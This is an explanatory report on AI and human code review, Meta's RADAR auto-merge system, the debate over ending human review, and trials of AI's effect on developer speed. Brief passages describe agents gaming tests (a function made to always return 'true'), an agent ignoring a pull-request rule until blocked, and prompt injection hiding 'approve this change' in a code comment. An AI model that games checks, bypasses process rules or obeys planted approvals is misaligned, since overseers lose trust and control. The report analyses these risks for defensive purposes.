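Two reviewers are most useful when they miss different things. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, the person misses 40% of the faults that the AI missed, so both miss

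40% × 40% = 16%.

If both reviewers find the same faults difficult, the overlap in what they miss is larger. In the worst case they miss exactly the same 40% of faults, and the second review adds nothing. Each reviewer's individual detection rate is therefore not enough to work out how many faults they will find together.

Yang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often human and AI reviewers miss the same bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs before merging and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that were hard for people were also harder for the AI. The AI missed 28% of all the bugs, and 18% were missed by both. That overlap is closer to the 14% expected if the AI's misses were independent of people's than to the 28% expected if people had missed every bug the AI missed. Together,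 people and the AI caught 82% of the bugs.

That result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the combination works. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed. The human reviewers also worked without seeing Claude's findings. If reading AI comments makes people search less, their misses will overlap more with the AI's than they do in these figures.

The AI was better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

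### Agents that review their own code

An AI reviewer seems most likely to miss the same errors as the author when both are the same model. If the shop's agent interpreted the specification to mean that checking a link's age when the page opens is enough, the same model could easily interpret it that way again during the review. Starting a new session clears the earlier conversation but doesn't change the model's habits or fill gaps in its knowledge.

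The results of direct tests are more complicated. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A second session of either the same model or the other one then read each solution and returned a final version without running any code. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

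| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5 considerably but had no net benefit for Claude, which fixed three of its own solutions and broke three others. A different model was not always a better reviewer, as GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's solutions and broke thirteen. The better pairing, Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, did slightly worse than Claude alone and cost about twice as much. On these tasks, having the stronger model write the code mattered more than having a different model review it. In real pull requests, an AI reviewer usually comments instead of rewriting the code, so a bad review would probably do less harm.

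*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured more directly how much reviewers' findings overlap, using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by new sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Of the errors that at least one reviewer found, both found 52% when they were sessions of the same model, compared with 37% to 46% when they were different models.

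This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but the other company's model may simply have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also discloses data problems. For example, Song excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

Having a different model review the code is therefore a sensible default, though choosing a weak reviewer just for variety makes little sense. Cuadron and Gupta's results also count against relying on either self-review or review by a different model, since none of the ten models they tested could reliably tell correct code from wrong code, regardless of its source.

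### How common is self-review?

In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe took part and 325 finished.

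Even if the 377 respondents had been chosen at random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 52%. The bigger uncertainty is who answered, since people who respond to a survey about AI code review are probably more interested in it than most, and several may work for the same company. The figure also describes what respondents believe about their organizations, so it isn't a share of companies or of code.

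Sponsorship can affect which questions a survey includes and which answers are publicized, though it doesn't make the number false. CodeRabbit sells a separate reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents that check their own work. The phrase "those agents" is also ambiguous. It could mean the same session, a new session of the same model, or another agent from the same vendor, and these may miss quite different errors.

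In another 2026 survey, LeadDev reported that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. Although that figure covers any use of AI for review, it is lower than the 47% in the other survey who relied on agents to review their own code, probably because the surveys had different respondents, questions and dates.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. The 47% therefore doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), based on 500 engineering leaders and also produced with LeadDev, found that 57% still had people review every line of AI-generated code. Harness sells tools for releasing software, so the same caution applies.

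Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations on GitHub in which an agent reviewed an agent's pull request, and in 94% of them the same agent had written and reviewed the code. They identified agents by account name, so they missed code that people had generated with AI and posted under their own names.

### Where an AI review fits

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. This keeps the two searches separate and still lets the reviewer use what the AI found, but it takes more of the reviewer's time than reading the AI's list first and checking only the comments on it.

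An author can use an AI reviewer before a colleague sees the change. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a similar process, in which the author decides which suggestions to accept, makes the changes and asks the AI again until it has no more suggestions or reaches a set limit. This should remove some obvious faults without influencing where the colleague looks, as long as the colleague doesn't see the earlier comments. It won't necessarily give the colleague less to do. In the Microsoft survey, using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

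Agarwal and colleagues found that developers generally expect fully automated review, with no human reviewer, to be faster, but disagree about whether it makes code better or worse. Removing human reviewers also takes away a way for people to learn the codebase. In the 2025 proposal, a named person decides whether the AI's review is enough, based on how critical and complex each change is. Meta lets an automatic system make this decision for some of its changes.

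## Which changes can be merged without a person reading them?

If the shop's agent deletes a function that no other code uses, a reviewer will probably find nothing wrong, but a mistake in rewriting the refund rules could cost the shop money within minutes. A team that can't read every change could let programs approve the first kind and save its reviewers for the second, but only if it has a reliable way to tell them apart.

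### How Meta sorts its changes

Over a year, monthly changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and the average change a person merged roughly doubled in length, which implies about three times as much code per developer. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that merges some changes without a person reading them and sends the rest to reviewers. Its requirements depend on where a change came from.

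| Source of the change | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| A program that applies a fixed rule, such as reorganizing imports | People approve the rule once, and RADAR skips the risk score and AI review for each change |
| A program that uses a language model to make one kind of edit | Every change needs a low risk score and an AI review |
| An agent that follows a stored prompt, called a runbook | The same, plus a 60-day track record and a daily limit |
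| A developer | An eligible author, a very low risk score and an AI review |

Suppose a runbook tells an agent to remove unused code. Its changes have to get through several checks.

1. **Track record.** Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged enough changes for these figures to mean something. RADAR also limits how many of its changes can merge each day, from 10 up to 2,000 for high-volume runbooks with good records.
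2. **Exclusions.** A person must review changes to open-source code, to code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and to anything that needs extra reviews. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks, including ones that have caused incidents. It also excludes any with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised.
3. **Risk score.** A model trained on past changes estimates how likely each new one is to cause an incident. Changes from approved runbooks with strong records must be among the safest 50%, and those from other runbooks among the safest 20%.
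4. **AI review.** A language model reads the change and sorts each part into safe and risky types. Safe types include removing unused code, adding tests and editing comments. Risky ones include bugs, security holes and high complexity. The model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and one risk signal is enough to send the change to a person.
5. **Fixed checks.** Ordinary programs then validate the change before it merges.

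An approved change waits for a while before merging, and a person can still reject it during that time.

Developers' own changes must meet a stricter score threshold. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and the author must belong to a team with an engineer on call for failures. A change that passes can merge immediately, and a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to skip that later reading too.

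The 60-day record is a sensible requirement because a runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly. It would mean much less for the shop's agent, which edits an email one day and the login system the next.

The AI review is harder to judge. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, ten models were barely better than chance at telling correct code from incorrect. RADAR mostly makes an easier check, such as whether a change only removes unused code, and sends doubtful cases to a person. But it can also approve changes to the software's behavior if the model considers them correct and low-risk, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often it approves faulty ones. One part of Meta set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively skipped the risk score and relied on the AI review.

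### What a risk score can do

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a company made 10,000 changes and 20 of them would cause incidents, this setting would flag 1,000 changes, including 12 of the 20, and miss the other 8.

| Group | Changes | Changes that cause incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
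| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

If people read only the flagged changes, they read a tenth as many and still see most of the dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers who rush through all 10,000 catch half of the faults, which is 10. If they spend the time on the flagged 1,000 instead and catch 80%, they find

12 × 80% = 9.6.

The company would lose almost nothing, but only if reviewers read more carefully. That may be difficult, since 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless.

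The score misses the other 8 faults, and their number grows with the amount of code. If agents help the company make three times as many changes, with the same quality and scoring accuracy, the unread group will contain 24 faulty changes, more than the 20 in all the changes the company used to make.

### Why the automatic merges look so safe

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. They report that its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

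Much of that gap comes from choosing the safest changes. In the example above, unflagged changes cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of flagged ones, even before any review. RADAR narrows the selection further by excluding sensitive code and favoring types of change that rarely break anything, such as deleting unused code. A person who reviewed only these changes would also let through very few incidents.

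The score may also explain why the two rates differ so much. It mainly predicts incidents, so sorting by it should remove a larger share of the changes that cause incidents than of those that are merely unwanted. People also revert some changes as a precaution.

The published rates probably flatter RADAR for another reason. They count incidents and reverts per change *reviewed*, and RADAR didn't merge 38% of those. If every revert and incident came from the changes it did merge, the rates per merged change would be

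1/3 × (535,290 ÷ 331,720) ≈ 0.54

for reverts and, by the same calculation, about 1/31 for incidents. This is the worst case, because some of the remaining changes presumably merged after a person had reviewed them. One detail counts in RADAR's favor. Experts examined all the incidents, and a footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though its wording is unclear.

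Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable, but they give no approval or incident rates from before then. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that other changes took three or four times as long.

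RADAR shows that a company with good tests and monitoring can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. Nothing here suggests that RADAR is unsafe, but the evidence doesn't show what would have happened if people had read those changes.

### After the merge

Merged code can still fail, so Meta, like the shop, releases it in stages and monitors the results. If something goes wrong, engineers *roll back* the change, returning users to the previous version. If the shop releases a broken checkout page to 1% of its 100,000 customers, it affects at most 1,000 people before someone turns it off.

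Gradual release works best for faults that are frequent, visible and quick to appear. Suppose a bug breaks one password reset in 10,000, and customers make 1,000 resets during the 1% stage. The chance that even one of them fails is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

The shop would probably widen the release without noticing anything. It would also miss the flaw that let someone leave a reset page open on a library computer, because monitoring detects only what somebody has decided to measure, and that flaw doesn't produce an error message.

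Other faults appear only under unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 with a bug that locked up servers under a certain type of load. The bug was in live use for over three months before an outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes it. But a release can look healthy for months before a fault appears, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

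Rolling back a change also can't undo all of its effects. If the change emailed every customer the wrong price, restoring the old code won't recall the emails. If it exposed personal data, someone may already have copied it. If a faulty discount function overwrote the totals of past orders, restoring the old function leaves the wrong totals in the database. Restoring a backup would erase the orders customers have placed since, so someone has to work out which records to repair.

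RADAR's score mainly predicts whether a change will cause an incident, not how hard the damage would be to undo. A smaller company could also require a person to read any change that deletes or rewrites stored data, moves money, sends messages or alters who can see what, however safe it looks.

### Should compulsory human review end?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents have made compulsory human review redundant. The paper presents no new data and rests on three claims:

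- **Agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost.** They can find defects, enforce conventions and write explanations that keep the team informed.
- **Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end.** People can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. Their queue also grows as agents get faster.
- **The costs of human review now exceed its benefits.** Developers in large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and better AI reviewers leave them fewer faults to find.

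The claim about human reviewers is well supported. The Microsoft survey found that reviewers read less thoroughly as their workload grew. But this shows only that people can't read everything carefully, and sorting the changes by whether they need a human reader would also deal with that.

The evidence on agents is mixed. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found more of the bugs than people had. But a gate must also give a verdict on each change, and Cuadron and Gupta's models did badly at that. Monperrus also supports the argument with agents' high scores on SWE-bench, although the maintainers in METR's study would have refused about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", which is wrong for language models.

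Yang and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the claim about costs. The AI alone found 72% of the bugs, and the AI and people together found 82%, so dropping the human reviewers would let through another 10 bugs in every 100. Catching those bugs is almost certainly worth a reviewer's time for the refund rules, but may not be for a help page.

Monperrus considers the objection that an AI reviewer may miss a defect and approve the change without showing any doubt, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. This should help, but Song's experiment found that models from different companies also overlap in what they find. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, it may also miss its own security holes, so Monperrus proposes reviewers that specialize in security. Another objection is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI in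 the code, such as "approve this change" in a comment. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this. It matters most where strangers can submit code, so RADAR's exclusion of open-source code looks wise.

The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements the agent can't see. With those exceptions, the proposal looks much like RADAR with a wider range of changes merged automatically.

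StrongDM, which builds security software, has rules that people must neither write nor review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents took shortcuts such as making a function always return "true". The team instead wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase so that agents can't adjust their code to fit them. A language model judges what share of runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour.

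Hidden scenarios are a good idea for any team because they directly address agents gaming their tests. As a replacement for review, they have the same weakness as other tests, since somebody has to think of each situation. An average can also hide the failures that matter. If 970 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 97%, whether the other 30 show an ugly page or let a stranger into an account. McCarthy gives no figures on defects or incidents, so readers can't tell how well the method works. It is also expensive, since the suggested minimum of $1,000 a day in model fees for each engineer comes to about $250,000 over 250 working days.

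Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rules upend the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for this. Better tests don't resolve that objection. A company can still name someone responsible for each release, but that person would be vouching for code nobody has read.

OpenAI has tried a less absolute version, in which people could review changes but didn't have to. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with roughly a million lines of code. Agents reviewed one another's work until all the agent reviewers were satisfied, and few checks could block a merge.

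Reading every line would have taken each engineer nearly six hours a day at Cisco's rate of 400 lines an hour. A million lines across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and the engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or over 2,300 lines.

The agents copied bad patterns already in the codebase, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote rules for good code and had agents check regularly for violations. Lopopolo acknowledges that the approach depends on heavy investment in that codebase, that the team doesn't know how the design will hold up over years, and that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. The users were also mostly OpenAI staff, so a bad merge did less harm than it would at a bank.

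A reply on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that the aim should be to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it. Security guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends much the same order: fixed rules, then checks by a model, then people where a decision needs judgment. AWS warns that sending every change to a person leads reviewers to approve out of habit.

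OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, sets firmer limits on what agents may do alone. In *付録 C*, the Japanese edition of an appendix on AI-assisted coding, it calls for review and approval of AI-generated server and release-system settings before anyone runs them, and for a separation of duties so that agents can't approve changes independently. This is narrower than requiring a person to read all code, but it protects the other checks, because an agent that can rewrite the release settings could switch them off.

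### What evidence would decide?

Apart from StrongDM, these positions differ mainly on how large the unread group should be. That depends on how many faults a person would catch in the changes that a system like RADAR approves. A company could measure that number by sending a randomly chosen half of the approved changes to human reviewers anyway and comparing incidents and reverts between the two halves.

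The experiment has to be large because incidents are rare. At the example's rate of 8 in 9,000, reliably detecting a 50% rise would take roughly 90,000 changes in each group. RADAR has reviewed 25,000 changes in a day and approves about 60%, so Meta could finish in about two weeks. If the true rate is much lower, as Meta's figures suggest, Meta would need many more changes or have to compare reverts instead of incidents.

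The shop can't run this experiment, but it can audit the changes that merged automatically. Each week, a colleague could read a random sample of them as carefully as if they were waiting for approval. If she reads 300 and finds no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number checked. That limit would be reassuring for help pages but far too weak for payments. The shop could also put known bad changes through the sorting process on a test copy and count how many get through, much as mutation testing does for tests. Neither check replaces the experiment, but both take little work.

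### What Amazon did after its outages

Amazon's response to a series of failures is the best-known example of a company tightening its checks on code changes, though Amazon disputes much of the story.

AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, had an outage in December 2025. The *Financial Times* later reported that AI tools had caused at least two AWS outages. A senior employee told the paper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening. AWS issued an unusually pointed public rebuttal, GeekWire reports, and Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. But The Stack reports that AWS introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

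Amazon's shopping site failed several times in March 2026. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to a failure on March 2 in which customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in another failure on March 5, after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

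The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon responded with a new rule, which The Decoder summarizes as requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

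Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, contrasts this with the leaked documents. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a briefing. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting.

Business Insider's documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which is broader than the disputed rule. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, document it in an internal tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Amazon's denial doesn't necessarily contradict the documents, because the reset covered changes to important systems whether or not AI had helped to write them.

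What a change could break is a better basis for a review rule than whether AI wrote it. Developers can't always say how much of a change AI wrote, and a rule that applies only to AI-assisted work gives them a reason not to mention using AI. Such a rule also sends trivial changes to senior engineers, who have little time to spare.

It is also unclear whether senior approval of AI-written code would have prevented the two March failures. If Amazon's account is right, the engineer got the bad advice in a conversation with a tool, which code review wouldn't normally cover. The March 5 change skipped an existing process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which also quotes Business Insider, says that some failures happened because basic safeguards, such as approval by two people, were missing or staff had bypassed them. Weber's agent similarly ignored the pull-request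 rule until she blocked it from writing to the shared codebase.

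## Do developers finish their tasks faster with AI?

Every gate in a supervised process takes time, so a team needs to know how much time the model saves on the work between the gates. Researchers have run randomized trials since 2022. In one, AI cut the time for a task by more than half, and in another it increased the time by almost a fifth. The trials differed in who took part, what they worked on and which tools they had. Their results are easiest to compare on an imaginary task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

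### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub's Copilot assistant in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and faster finishers earned more. Timing stopped when the code passed twelve tests, which the participants could read in advance. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

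The task suited the tool very well. It involved almost no existing code, the tests defined success, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many similar servers. The uncertainty is also large because only 35 people in each group finished. The 95% *confidence interval*, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data after allowing for chance, runs from 21% less time to 89% less. According to Michels and colleagues, a lab study by the consultancy McKinsey found savings of a similar size, but every later study of a broader population found smaller savings.

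Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 Google engineers to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, using the company's internal systems. Half of them could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description. That half averaged 96 minutes and the other half 114. After adjusting for seniority and for how much people normally code, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the AI features saved 21% of the time. The interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the data are also compatible with no saving.

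The largest experiment counted output instead of timing tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in total. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, the companies ran the trials themselves and gave Copilot to some engineers before the rest. Developers using it completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 10.3 percentage points, so two standard errors either side gives a range of about 6% to 46%.

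If developers finished 26% more tasks in the same hours and the tasks stayed the same size, a task that used to take 100 minutes would take about 79, which is close to Google's estimate. But Copilot may have led people to split their work into more pull requests. The three results also varied a lot. Thomas (2026), a German team lead, notes in the evidence review *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* that the effect was clearly larger than its uncertainty only at Microsoft.

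*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-week trial at a large software company, in which 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work. Thomas reports that the company's records for the 106 developers showed no change in how many code changes or pull requests they made, or in how long they took. Three weeks is too short to rule out a gain like the one Cui and colleagues found, but the trial does show that people can feel a benefit that doesn't appear in the records.

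These trials had mixed results on who benefits most. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Peng and colleagues' data suggested the same. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### METR's 2025 trial

All of these trials used assistants from 2024 or earlier, and the two that timed people gave them an exercise. METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), timed 16 experienced developers on real work in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. It randomized 246 tasks instead of people. The projects averaged about ten years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code.

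Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer chose a real task, such as a bug to fix, and split anything that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on it.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request.
5. The developer made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time spent.

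Setting the tasks before the coin flip keeps developers from looking faster by splitting the work afterwards, as they could if the study counted pull requests. The reported time included the developer's own corrections after review, but not the reviewer's time.

The trial ran from February to June 2025. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which could suggest code, answer questions or work as an agent. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

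Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The table shows what people expected and what happened, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' own forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The interval for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after months of using it.

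### Why were they slower?

Becker and colleagues considered twenty possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed:

- **Too much optimism.** Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was costing time could have stopped. The developers thought it was saving time.
- **Expertise.** The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. One, who maintained a specialized part of a project, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Others said AI helped a lot with unfamiliar tools.
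- **Large, old codebases.** Developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code, and they then had to find and undo those edits.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The AI didn't know, for example, that one odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

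The screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, which would be about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, most of which would have meant the slowdown came from how the experiment was run. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recorded sessions where it wasn't allowed. Most used a similar editor with and without AI, and those developers were also slower with AI. Other ways of calculating the result also showed a slowdown.

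The remaining nine are uncertain, and some of them could change what the slowdown means. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If they were adding useful extras, some of the additional time went into those. AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster, as some developers reported, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

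The effect of practice is harder to judge. Prior experience with Cursor made no clear difference in METR's trial. In another trial, *Echoes of AI*, 151 participants worked on a small Java application. AI cut the median time to add a feature by about 31%, and by about 56% for habitual AI users, according to the post *AI coding tools and productivity*. But people who benefit more from AI are more likely to use it habitually, so practice may not explain the difference.

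The trial was too small to test these explanations properly, because testing each one means splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups. Becker and colleagues present them as suggestive, and caution that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. If the shop's developer had just joined the company, her situation would be quite different from that of the 16 developers in the trial.

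### The second METR trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted over 800 tasks, and METR paid them $50 an hour. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less.

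| Trial | Period | Minutes with AI (100 without) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | 44 | 11 to 79 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 2024 | 79 | 60 to 103 |
| METR, first trial | early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| METR, returning developers | from August 2025 | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| METR, new developers | from August 2025 | 96 | 85 to 109 |

The interval for the returning developers ranges from a saving of more than a third to a slight slowdown, so the trial couldn't settle whether AI makes a difference. The saving for new developers looks smaller, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be luck. The first trial's 19% slowdown is outside both of the later intervals, which suggests that things had improved since early 2025, although that trial's own interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%.

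A confidence interval also accounts only for chance, such as random assignment happening to put easier tasks in the AI group. It doesn't cover mistakes in how the trial chose its tasks or measured the time, which METR thinks were serious.

Some developers declined to join METR's trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

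An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. An agent cuts four of them to 20 minutes and the other six only to 95. The average with AI is

(4 × 20 + 6 × 95) ÷ 10 = 65 minutes.

If she doesn't submit the four because she can't face doing them by hand, the trial includes only the other six. The measured time will be 95 minutes, so a saving of 35% looks like 5%. Adding more developers won't help if they all do the same thing, because the coin flip can only balance the tasks that people submit. The lower pay probably made this worse, since it gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks.

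Trials that time one task at a time don't measure what a developer gets done on other work while an agent runs. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. An agent takes 50 minutes to do it, and the developer spends another 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. She works on something else while the agent runs. The agent seems to have saved nothing if she reports 60 minutes, and 50 minutes if she reports 10. The actual gain depends on what she finished in the meantime.

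METR therefore calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low. But it says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how large the error might be. In METR's data, AI saved 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have saved about as much on these as in the best cases in the data, which gives a saving of about 20%. TFD calls this a rough guess. It could be too high, because half is probably too large a share, or too low, because the missing tasks may include ones like the 20-hour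 example, where AI saves far more than on anything in the data.

METR has several ideas for a better design, each with a drawback. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could hold any back, but that would mean going back to exercises like the web server. It could have each person use AI for everything or for nothing, but the trial would need more participants, and people who refuse to work without AI would still stay away. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more of those people to take part. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary work, though neither involves random assignment.

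### How much faster do developers think they are?

METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, in May 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more value they were producing, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The two measures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose the shop's developer has an agent build a chart of password resets in one hour instead of the ten it would have taken by hand. She was ten times as fast, but if nobody would have built the chart by hand, she spent an hour on something that may be worth very little rather than saving nine hours. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, suggests that this is common. Respondents described using agents to explore, to work in unfamiliar code,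 and to do tasks they would otherwise have put off.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

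The median survey respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the developers in the trial also thought AI made them faster, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

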